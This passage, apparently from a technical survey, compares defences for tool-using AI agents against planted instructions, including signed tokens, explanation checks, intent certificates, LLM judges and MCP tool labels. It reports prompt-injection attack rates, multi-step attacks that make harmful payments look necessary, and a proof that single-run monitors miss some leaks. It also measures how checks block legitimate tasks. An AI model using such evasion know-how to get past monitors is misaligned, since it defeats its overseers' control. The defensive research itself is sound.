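Tests with more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, used banking and GitHub tasks. The models completed every banking task in every arrangement. On GitHub, the number of tasks each model completed varied by at most one out of 27 between arrangements. None of the GitHub attacks succeeded even without a guard, so these runs show that Agenra had little effect on task completion, but not that it prevented any attacks.

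The samples are small, and the agent tests used policies that predate the origin rule. Agenra blocked no more of the fixed attacks than the handwritten guard did. Its advantage is that people can prove properties of its decisions and check changes to its permissions in advance.

### AgentCap: a signed token for each allowed call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) divides the work between a policy engine and a gateway in front of the tools. The policy engine decides whether to allow a call and, if so, issues a signed token. The gateway accepts the call only with a valid token. The token is a version of Hardy's capability, made for one request.

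The engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent is not in isolation after suspicious behaviour
- the requested capability is in the company's catalogue
- the protected arguments have support in a trusted source
- the policy permits the intent that the model declares
- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the agent already holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first
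- the new token would not complete a forbidden combination of permissions

In the sample policy for banking, a token for sending money works for one call and expires after 30 seconds. The agent must first hold a token for reading the account balance.

The software renewal would probably get a token, because the supplier number is in the company's contract file. The annual plan is harder for AgentCap to refuse. Its published policy language has no field for a maximum amount, and the "budget" in a token is a number of calls. If the company protects only the recipient, the annual plan gets a token too. If it also protects the amount, the figure has to appear in a trusted source. The 480 dollars would then pass if the contract file listed that figure, and the 4,800 dollars would fail if that figure appeared only on the vendor's website. But this checks the source of the number and not its size,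 so the annual plan would still get a token if the contract file also listed its price.

#### What tokens add and what they cost

The gateway can verify a token's signature without contacting the engine, which helps when the tools run on another machine. An agent can delegate its permission to a helper agent. The helper's token keeps the same action and resource, and cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original. Each token refers to the record of the decision behind it, which makes later audits easier.

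The company must now protect the engine's signing key, because anyone who steals it can create permissions. A signature shows that the engine allowed the call when it issued the token, but the company may have withdrawn permission since then, so the gateway still has to check whether the token is revoked and how many calls remain. The token's fields do not include the call's arguments, so the software that requests the token has to send the gateway exactly the arguments that the engine checked. The added computing time is negligible, with a median of 0.067 milliseconds to issue a token and 0.080 to verify one.

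The trust score could cause more trouble. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each denial reduces it by 30%, while each normal outcome raises it by only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One denial lowers it to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for sending money. If the engine refused the annual plan, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes in a row before it could make the permitted renewal. Two more denials would put the agent in isolation. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings and report that the legitimate request in each trial remained authorised, but a company whose agents suggest better deals would want a lower threshold for payments.

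#### AgentCap's results against attacks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of tasks with planted instructions.

| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

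Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The others used arguments that the policy did not protect or data that it did not mark as untrusted.

Each result comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao finalised their AgentDojo policies before the tests, but based them on the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. A company rarely has a complete list of its agent's future tasks, so it should expect more gaps in its policies and more mistaken refusals.

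### History: CaMeL and Progent

Agenra and AgentCap develop ideas from two 2025 systems. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the plan from the user's request so that untrusted data cannot redirect it, and attaches capabilities to individual values. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments. A language model writes and updates these rules, and a solver checks whether each update would widen the agent's permissions. Updates that would do so need approval. Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. AgentCap's check on the source of an argument resembles CaMeL's tracking of values, while Agenra adds limits on use to rules like Progent's.

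### Whether fixed rules block legitimate work

Rules written in advance will sometimes block actions the principal wants. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general assistant that can send money, which the user may ask to refund someone or only to summarise an inbox. A permanent rule either blocks the refund or leaves the money open to theft while the assistant summarises the inbox. The researchers therefore generate new rules for each task, and report that agents under these rules complete nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. A procurement agent has a narrower job, but a fixed limit can still block a purchase the principal wants, as when sales tax takes the renewal over the limit, to 518.40 dollars.

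Several studies measured how many ordinary, attack-free tasks agents fail to complete because of such checks. The figures for CaMeL and Progent come from a summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026).

| System | Tasks | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | −7 | Singh and Srinivasa |
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | −3.1 | Singh and Srinivasa |
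| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | −3.1 | Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | −7.2 | Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | −11.7 | Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | −5.9 | Suresh and Gao |
| LeanGuard, with explanations | τ²-bench (customer service) | −1.8 | Sankar and colleagues |
| LeanGuard, no permission to change anything | DTap (seven kinds of application) | −40.6 | Sankar and colleagues |

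Most of the losses are between 2 and 12 points, much smaller than the objection might suggest. They also depend on who runs the test. When Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o, it completed 68.0% of the tasks, about 13 points less than the undefended agent. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks according to Singh and Srinivasa's summary, but only 38% in Kairos's tests.

The large loss on DTap came more from missing permissions than from the checking itself. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them, so tasks that required a change generally failed. The telecom tasks rarely required changes, and the agents completed about 75% of them with or without the monitor, while the monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%. A company that gives its procurement agent no grant to pay should expect the same loss on tasks that require payment.

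Stricter rules do not always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on calls that a task needed and calls that it did not. Each defence was scored by the share of unneeded calls it would have allowed, weighted by harm, so that an unneeded payment counted 27 times as much as an unneeded read of the user's own data. Two defences had scores that differed by less than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks.

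Blocking a forbidden call can help the agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tools that accept a forbidden change without an error, so the task fails although the transcript looks successful. A check can prevent this if the system's current state is enough to show that the change breaks the rules. It doesn't help when the tool already refuses such changes, or when the tasks never lead the agent to attempt them.

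As with ActPlane, the information in a refusal also affects how well the agent does. On τ²-bench, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when LeanGuard told them only that a call had not run. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the drop from 72.7% was not statistically significant. With these explanations, agents later carried out 48 refused actions correctly, up from 34. All five models were fairly small, and one did worse with explanations than without.

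Sankar and colleagues also built a search that looks for a permitted call close to the refused one. In replays of old refusals, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of their arguments, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. This search would not solve the sales tax problem, because the highest permitted payment is 500 dollars and the vendor is owed 518.40. The agent has to tell the manager that the renewal needs another 18.40 dollars, so she can decide whether to raise the limit.

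## Using stated purposes and explanations without trusting them

An agent's stated reason for a payment cannot authorise it, but the company can still use the reason. Suppose the agent says it is renewing 40 seats for October, but its tool call orders a year of licences. The mismatch suggests that the agent has made a mistake or been misled by planted text, so the monitor should stop the call. The explanation is useful even if it does not reflect why the model made the call, because the monitor compares it only with the call and the company's records.

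Several designs from 2026 let an agent's explanation make a decision stricter but never looser, so an inconsistent explanation can get a call blocked, but a persuasive one doesn't give the agent any extra permission. AIRGuard applies the same rule to its risk estimates.

### Checking an explanation against the company's records

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, require the agent to submit a structured explanation with each tool call. Its fields, which they call typed claims, cover:

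- the kind of request the agent is serving
- the tool it has chosen
- the policy rules it relies on
- the effect it expects, including any amount and recipient
- the level of risk and its own uncertainty
- any untrusted content in its context
- references to the current records of the request, the policy and the call

The agent may add a short plain-language summary, but the summary cannot help authorise the call. The design does not need the model's chain of thought either.

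The company's server holds its own version of most of these facts, including the certified intent, a record of what the user's request permits. The server follows four steps to decide on a call.

1. It applies the ordinary permission checks, which return allow, review or deny.
2. It compares each claim with its own records. If a claim contradicts a critical fact, such as the tool, the recipient or the amount, the result is deny. If a record is unavailable, or the agent understates the risk or declares high uncertainty, the result is review. If everything matches, the result is allow, except that a high-risk tool always goes to review.
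3. It applies any further controls on the effect, such as a preview of what the call would change.
4. It takes the strictest of the three results.

With the results ordered as allow < review < deny, the last step is

d\* = max(d₀, d_E, d_X)

where d₀ is the result of the ordinary checks, d_E comes from the explanation and d_X from the controls on the effect. The maximum cannot be less strict than any of its terms, so no explanation can turn a refusal into an approval.

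The server can use some of the agent's claims only as reasons to restrict a call. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the server sends the call to review, but declaring low uncertainty does not make approval more likely. If the agent has read an email from outside the company and leaves it out of the explanation, the server denies the call.

#### The rule for amounts

For an amount, the explanation has to lie between the call and the certified intent:

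b(x) ≤ b(e) ≤ b(C)

Here b(x) is the amount in the call, b(e) is the amount in the explanation, and b(C) is the most the certified intent allows, which is 500 dollars for the software renewal.

| Call, b(x) | Explanation, b(e) | Limit, b(C) | Result of this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | $480 | $500 | Passes |
| $4,800 | $4,800 | $500 | Deny, because the explanation exceeds the limit |
| $4,800 | $480 | $500 | Deny, because the call exceeds the explanation |
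| $480 | $518.40 | $500 | Deny, because the explanation exceeds the limit |

A monitor could reach the first three results by comparing the call with the limit and ignoring the explanation. The explanation changes only the last result, where the agent entered 480 dollars but explained that the company would pay 518.40 after sales tax, a total that the call does not include. This check therefore adds little protection against a call that openly exceeds the limit, but it can reveal expected effects that the call does not show.

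#### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios based on eight kinds of task. In 96 of them, the explanation or the call contradicted a critical fact. They then connected the checker to software that turns approved proposals into drafts, and ran 48 contradictory cases through the combined system. For comparison, they tested three weaker checks.

| What the check required | Contradictions allowed, of 96 | Contradictions that reached a draft, of 48 |
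|---|---|---|
| Any written reason | 60 | 48 |
| The correct format | 55 | 44 |
| The correct format, and a match with the tool, operation, resource and amount in the call | 35 | 28 |
| A match with all the server's facts | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the expected answers came from the same rules that the program implements, so the tests mainly show that the program follows its rules. The results for the weaker checks are more informative because they show how many inconsistent calls can come with a written reason or a properly completed form, though these figures also depend on which contradictions the researchers chose to include. In the drafting test, the full check also correctly let through all 16 doubtful cases and all 4 consistent ones. No action in that test could take effect, so the test did not show how the check performs when real payments follow.

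A third test asked whether models can write these explanations. Four hosted models made 224 attempts on 12 invented tasks, with the relevant facts supplied in the prompt. The server's decision matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts. Of the 25 mismatches, 17 came from one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and eight from failures of a hosting service. When the models revised their explanations after feedback, the number of matches fell to 66, because eight attempts got worse and three improved. The models also repaired 19 of 32 deliberately faulty explanations. The server approved none of the 64 first or revised attempts that it should have denied.

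Zhu and Wang adapted one external set of cases, 23 proposed banking calls, from AgentDojo. Twelve were attacks, and the ordinary rule for high-risk tools already held all twelve for review. The explanation check denied them instead, which prevented no additional payments but would have spared a reviewer twelve harmful requests.

### Intent certificates: narrowing permissions to the request

The explanation check needs a reliable record of what the user asked for. Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a way to produce one in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. They note that an agent's standing permissions are usually broader than any single request requires. A company may let its procurement agent read invoices, export them and pay vendors for different jobs. When the manager asks only for a summary of this month's invoices, the agent doesn't need to export anything or pay anyone.

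An intent certificate narrows the permissions for that request.

1. A gateway in front of the tools takes the manager's message after confirming who sent it. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's own earlier answers cannot contribute to the certificate.
2. The gateway works out which kinds of action the message asks for, on which resources and within what limits. It records these with a confidence score and an expiry time. Fixed rules, a language model or a combination of the two may do the interpreting.
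3. It hides any tool that the certificate does not cover.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks it against both the standing permissions and the certificate. The call needs to pass both.

In one example, a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50. If the agent loses the decimal point and submits 2350, the gateway refuses the call even though the agent is allowed to create entries. Another user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one she approves. The first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion after she has picked a record.

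Here the principal supplies the purpose, and the gateway interprets it. A misreading cannot give the agent a permission the company withheld, because the standing permissions still apply, but it can leave the agent with more than the manager meant to allow. If the gateway read "renew the software" as covering any payment to the vendor, only the 500-dollar limit in the grant would stop the agent from paying for the annual plan.

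#### How well models write certificates

In the main test, three open-weight models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts but carried none of them out. In 24 of the 40, the call had an inflated amount and the limits in the certificate were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description steered the agent towards creating a record.

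A separate test helps to explain these failures. The models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the right limits on resources in only 18% to 58%. They usually identified a request to create something, but often missed details of what to create, where or how much.

The agents also did poorly in 108 trials with harmless requests, completing none without review and producing an acceptable draft in only 36. Zhu and Wang later rescored the recorded runs with stricter rules for limits, which would have blocked all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the acceptable ones from 36 to 15.

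These are small tests on tasks the researchers wrote, and the models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) are well behind current ones, which may extract limits more reliably. For payments, a company can avoid much of the difficulty by having the manager enter the amount and vendor in a form.

### DelegateGuard: passing a purpose to another agent

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the purpose has to go with it. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a trusted program called an adapter turns the user's task into a capability. The capability names its holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may delegate it further. An agent that delegates work can narrow any of these but cannot add to them. If someone cancels the original task, every capability derived from it stops working.

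Suppose the procurement agent asks a helper to format a comparison of renewal prices. The helper's purpose might be "renewal/format", which falls within the original purpose, "renewal", and its only permitted destination is the procurement agent. If the helper follows a planted instruction to email the contract to an outsider, the monitor refuses the call because the outsider's address is not a permitted destination. Describing the email as formatting would not help, because the call must meet several conditions and a matching purpose is only one of them.

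AgentCap lets the model declare its own intent, whereas in DelegateGuard the adapter sets the original purpose and the agents can only choose narrower ones.

#### What the purpose contributes

Tran-Truong and colleagues tried 26 attacks on DelegateGuard, most of which stayed within the permissions the agent already had. None of the attempts to manipulate the purpose succeeded. Three other attacks succeeded, each by putting secret information in a code review comment that outsiders could read. The grant allowed such comments, and the monitor does not examine their content. A simple list of permitted destinations let through the same three attacks. In ten further cases, the user had cancelled the task or the agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the list blocked none.

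In longer runs with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 cases without a monitor and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. All nine of those attacks used the public code review comments. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks.

The result depends heavily on the adapter. When the researchers added one outside web address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the purpose in the grant had not changed. A purpose can help to organise permissions and explain refusals, but it cannot make up for an overly broad list of permitted destinations.

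### The rival approach: a model that judges relevance

Under all three designs, the agent may need a step that nobody foresaw. Suppose the vendor starts requiring a renewal code that customers must look up on a new page of its website. The grant does not mention this page, so the monitor refuses the lookup and the renewal fails. A language model that read the manager's request could probably tell that the lookup was necessary. But if its judgement allowed the call, a model's view of what serves the purpose would become a source of permission.

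*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) combines such a judge with fixed checks. Before the agent starts, one model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes permissions for the task. Each permission specifies a tool, its effect, where sensitive arguments must come from, and how many times the agent may use it. Ordinary code then checks every call. If no permission covers a call, a separate model reviews it and may issue a new permission for that task. If it does, the agent proposes the call again, and the code checks it against the new permission.

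The purpose therefore comes from the user's request, but models interpret it twice, and the second interpretation can allow more than the first did. The results below come from tests with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant instructions in tool results or in the agent's stored memory.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
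|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence, no new permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| ToolFence, no checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |

Letting the judge add permissions raised task completion by 8.5 percentage points and successful attacks by only 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the judge has an advantage on steps that nobody wrote rules for. But the judge relied on the fixed checks around it. Without the checks on arguments, nearly a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

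#### How precise a new permission has to be

Li and colleagues also measured how many unauthorised calls a new permission would let through. They used 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones, many of which they constructed for the test. A permission that named only the tool allowed 89% of the unauthorised calls. One that also fixed the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses allowed 5.95% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and none on Agent Security Bench. Both versions allowed every legitimate call. These rates cover only the checks made after the judge issues a permission, so they do not show how often the judge issues one wrongly.

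The remaining errors were five calls from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The check accepted the argument because it came from the required source.

#### Attacks that make a harmful step look necessary

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attacks unfold over many steps. Attacks succeeded in 29.4% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, although both rates were less than half what they were without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions across several records until a harmful action looks necessary to the work. The judge may then approve a permission that is too broad.

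The judge in these tests was GPT-4.1-mini, and a current model might be harder to mislead. But even a judge that nobody could mislead would establish only that a payment is relevant, not that the company has agreed to it. The company could therefore keep some of the flexibility by letting the judge approve steps that only read public information, such as looking up the renewal code, while requiring a grant for every payment.

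### Purpose as a label and purpose as a plan

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem before language-model agents existed, because privacy policies often allow an organisation to use personal data only for certain purposes. In 2008, Byun and Li published a model of purpose-based access control for databases. The organisation labels its data with permitted and prohibited purposes, so it might allow an address to be used for delivery but not for marketing. A user requesting data states a purpose, and the database checks that this purpose is permitted for both the data and the user's role.

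A delivery clerk therefore cannot open the data by claiming a marketing purpose. But an employee who works in both delivery and marketing can state whichever purpose gives access to an address, then use the address for the other purpose. The database checks which purposes the employee may claim, but it cannot detect how the employee then uses the data. In their comparison of access-control methods, Zhu and Wang accordingly describe this one as based on a declared purpose, with only a partial check of a call's effects.

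Tschantz, Datta and Wing gave a more demanding definition of purpose in 2012, under which an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. They represent planning as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions whose results are uncertain, and use the purpose to score the outcomes. An auditor can then compare a record of someone's actions with the best plans for the permitted purpose. Actions that fit none of those plans are evidence of a violation, but a person whose actions do fit may still have had another purpose, because the same actions can serve both.

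This definition also suggests why long attacks can mislead a judge like ToolFence's. A false record that makes a payment seem necessary changes which plan appears best, though the user's purpose stays the same.

### What a monitor cannot detect in a single run

A monitor that examines one run at a time will miss some violations, even with a clear purpose and an honest record of events. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves this for restrictions on how an agent may use what it knows when it discloses something. Its example is a scheduling assistant, and the procurement agent could face the same problem.

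Suppose the manager asks the agent to arrange a call with the vendor. The agent is allowed to reveal when she is free but not why she is busy. Consider two possible versions of Monday. In both, she is busy at nine and free at ten and eleven.

| | Nine o'clock appointment | Free times | Time the agent offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Staff meeting | 10 and 11 | 10 |
| Run B | Demonstration by a rival vendor | 10 and 11 | 11 |

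Each offer is acceptable by itself, because the manager is free at that time and the message does not mention her other appointment. Comparing the two runs shows that the agent's offer depended on why she was busy. A vendor that knew this pattern could infer from an offer of eleven o'clock that she was meeting a rival.

The restriction on purpose therefore has to compare runs. For any two runs t and t′:

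if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the request and any other unrestricted input, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent may read. D selects the part of hi(t) that the purpose allows the agent to use, in this case the free and busy times. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the features that matter to the policy, such as the time offered. Runs A and B have the same request and free times but different offers, so together they break the rule.

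A single run always satisfies the rule, because there is no other run to compare it with. If a monitor checks one run at a time, any run it flags complies on its own, so the flag is a false alarm. Such a monitor can avoid false alarms only by letting every run through, including A and B. This holds however capable the monitor is, so a better language model would not help.

#### The assumptions

The result depends on three conditions.

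- **The monitor never raises a false alarm.** It could catch the leak by blocking every offer made after the agent has read the reasons, but it would also block harmless offers.
- **The agent has some choice about what to disclose.** If the manager requires it to offer the earliest free time, a monitor can check each run separately and will reject run B.
- **The monitor cannot compare runs.** A monitor that sees both A and B can detect the difference.

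The theorem concerns disclosure, so a monitor can still check the renewal's vendor, amount and number of payments within one run. It can also keep a running total. Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which several permitted disclosures could add up to more than the user had agreed to share. The agent exceeded the agreed amount in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in none of 60 when a guard tracked the total.

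Comparing two runs is not always enough. If an agent picks among the free times at random, its offers may differ between runs by chance. An auditor then needs many runs to estimate whether the offers depend on the hidden information, and no finite number of runs can give a certain answer for every possible agent.

#### Tests with models as monitors

Pandey and colleagues asked nine models to judge ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each, one action at a time. Eight models approved every action in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked at least one action in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious leak every time. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17. The results agree with the proof, although ten versions of one example are a narrow test.

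The theorem establishes a gap in what monitors can detect, but it doesn't show that agents commonly exploit it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak information this way in any of 80 trials, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its leak rate at 3.7% for that task. An early analysis had suggested a leak, but the program that processed the messages had counted a difference in wording as a leak when the times offered were the same.

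A company that cares about such leaks can accept some false alarms, compare runs as they happen, or test the agent in advance with different hidden reasons. It can also prevent the leak by writing each disclosure only from information the purpose allows. For the vendor call, the calendar tool could return free and busy times without appointment titles.

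## Where permission checks based on labels fail

A label is a short tag that a check relies on, such as "read-only" on a tool or "trusted" on a piece of data. A monitor can test a label almost instantly, without knowing much about the action, so it could let every read-only tool run and ask a person about the rest. But a label is somebody's summary, and it usually covers a narrower question than whether the principal has permitted this effect. The check fails in different ways depending on whether the label describes a tool, a piece of data or the agent's own action.

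### Labels on tools

MCP lets a server attach optional labels, called annotations, to each tool it offers. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains four of these annotations, which are hints set to true or false. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of what could happen to the procurement agent if a reassuring hint were wrong.

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | If a reassuring value is wrong |
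|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | A tool that looks up invoices also marks them as paid |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something, instead of only adding to it | True | A tool that adds a supplier's phone number overwrites its bank details |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | False | A retry after a lost receipt pays the vendor twice |
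| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside parties | True | A formatting tool sends the contract to another company |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's maker writes these labels and can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A permission check that accepts the labels therefore lets the party being checked decide the outcome, as does a check that accepts an agent's stated purpose.

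While the designers were discussing the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint it could not trust. The designers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server. Model Context Protocol reports that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. Such a client trusts an installed server from a stranger as much as one from the company itself.

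The cautious defaults make the problem worse. A client that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as able to change things, destroy things and reach outsiders. A label can therefore change the client's decision only by marking the tool as safer than the default, and those are the labels that require trust. A warning label helps only a client that would otherwise be less careful.

The hints also omit much of what matters for payments, including whether a tool spends money. A payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so the maker of pay_vendor could honestly mark it non-destructive, although many people would consider an irreversible loss of 480 dollars destructive. Even a true idempotentHint does not let the agent check whether an earlier payment went through.

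#### How many tools have labels

Two studies from the summer of 2026 counted annotations on tools in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) queried all the remote servers on the list. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

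| | Trofimov and Novikov | Afsar |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that supplied tools | 4,838 | 194 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no annotations | 26.0% | 58.8% |
| What the sample leaves out | Servers that run only locally, and remote servers that did not respond | Remote servers, local servers outside npm, and sampled servers that did not start or needed credentials |

The lower figure depends heavily on one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools in the census and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the remaining tools have no annotations, which is closer to Afsar's result.

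Afsar's sample is random, but only 195 of the 400 servers ran, and one of those offered no tools. Of the rest, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable. Payment services usually need credentials, so the servers that ran probably include few of them. Afsar had earlier found that 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, which suggests that surveys of popular software understate how often annotations are missing.

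Neither study tested whether the labels were accurate. A label can also be present but meaningless. In the census, 65.8% of tools had a value for destructiveHint, but the hint is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. It applied to just 12.9% of the tools and marked 3.1% as destructive.

An unlabelled tool isn't necessarily dangerous. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on all their tools and 122 had none, so a missing label mostly reflects the habits of the server's developer. A tool that reports exchange rates and a tool that closes bank accounts look the same if neither is annotated.

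Treating every unlabelled tool as destructive is safe, but it leads to many unnecessary questions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 25 popular applications with a sample of tools, including some that an automated search had wrongly flagged as destructive. By default, the applications would question the user in 32.5% of the pairings with these harmless tools. If every application asked about every tool that lacked a label marking it as harmless, the share would rise to 82.6%.

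The same change would still let 5.4% of the pairings with destructive tools run without approval, because the server had marked the tool read-only or non-destructive. The share is at least 10.6% across a wider set of 41 programs, counting destructive tools that the automated search had missed. Some of these labels may be defensible, since language models decided which tools counted as destructive, and two people who checked a sample of those decisions considered a few of the actions reversible or harmless.

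#### Labels written from the tool's description

A company could ignore the server's hints and have a model label each tool from its name, description and arguments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of human annotators for 120 tools. The model and the annotators agreed on 95.8% of labels for a tool's main action, 85.7% for the sensitivity of its data, and 86.6% for whether it reaches outside parties.

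These rates are high, but the annotators also worked only from the name, description and arguments. They did not run the tools or read their code, so if a description is wrong, the model and the annotators can agree on the same wrong label.

Wrong descriptions are fairly common. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% did not match. They count a tool as inconsistent under this condition:

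Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Φ_claim is the tool's behaviour as described, and Φ_act is what the code does. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the declared and actual side effects. The second half of the condition covers any side effect the description leaves out. If the monitor derives a call's effects from such a description, the tool will do more than the monitor checked, which breaks the first link in Zhang and Zhang's chain.

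One example is a tool that describes itself as a weather lookup but also saves the city to a history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm. Shi and colleagues attribute many mismatches between description and code to ordinary causes, such as developers changing code without updating the documentation.

However, the 9.93% includes mismatches that are not hidden dangers. In the most common mismatch, the description overstated what the code does, which may waste the agent's time but does not exceed the permissions granted. The figure is also an estimate, because a language model made the comparisons.

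#### Repairing tool labels

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP should require labels instead of leaving them optional, and that companies should either limit agents to trusted vendors or have someone certify the labels before connecting a tool. Requiring labels would fill the gaps that the two surveys found, but a server could still supply false values. Certification is more useful because someone other than the tool's maker vouches for the label.

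For a procurement agent, the best fix is probably a tested registry record, backed by limits from outside the tool. Model Context Protocol recommends such limits, through network controls or a sandbox, when a company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, because an annotation does not enforce anything.

Even accurate labels on every tool would miss risks that arise from combinations. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send messages out. An attacker who controls some of that content may trick the agent into disclosing the data. The procurement agent has all three abilities if it can open contracts, read vendors' web pages and send email. A correct label on the email tool would not reveal this danger, which also depends on what the agent has read, so the monitor has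 to label data as well as tools.

### Labels on data

Kairos and AgentCap check whether important values in a tool call came from a trusted source. This provenance check is a good defence against planted text, such as new bank details in an email.

A trusted source can supply a value that nobody authorised. Suppose the company bought its design software through a reseller until last year, and the supplier file still lists the reseller under number 3118. The agent finds the old entry and proposes to pay 480 dollars to supplier 3118 instead of the current vendor, supplier 2071. The provenance check passes because the number comes from the company's own file and correctly identifies the reseller, even though the grant covers only the current vendor.

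*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example of a value that is "trusted but unauthorised". A user asks the agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address is genuine, but the directory lists everyone the company writes to, so finding an address there doesn't show whom the user meant. An outdated directory or an old email thread can cause such mistakes without an attacker, but an insider could also plant a document to cause them.

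#### Comparing the value with the request

IntentFlow, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, sits between the agent and its tools and checks each argument of a call. It works from a contract that lists what the user asked for, including the action and the expected recipient, file or web address. A directory written by hand translates phrases such as "my manager" into an address. IntentFlow then traces each value in the call to its source and applies this rule to any argument that determines whom or what the call reaches:

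Safe(a) ⇔ IntentAuthorises(v, a, I) and ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

Here *a* is the argument, *v* is its value, *I* is the contract and *P* is the policy on sources. An argument's role is the part it plays in the call, such as recipient or message text. The value must match the request and come from a permitted source. In the payment to the reseller, the value comes from a permitted source but does not match the request.

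The researchers tested 50 cases across five families of wrong value, with every value taken from trusted internal material. The table shows how many wrong calls each check let through. The middle column covers their simplified version of CaMeL's check, which accepts a value only if it appears word for word in the request.

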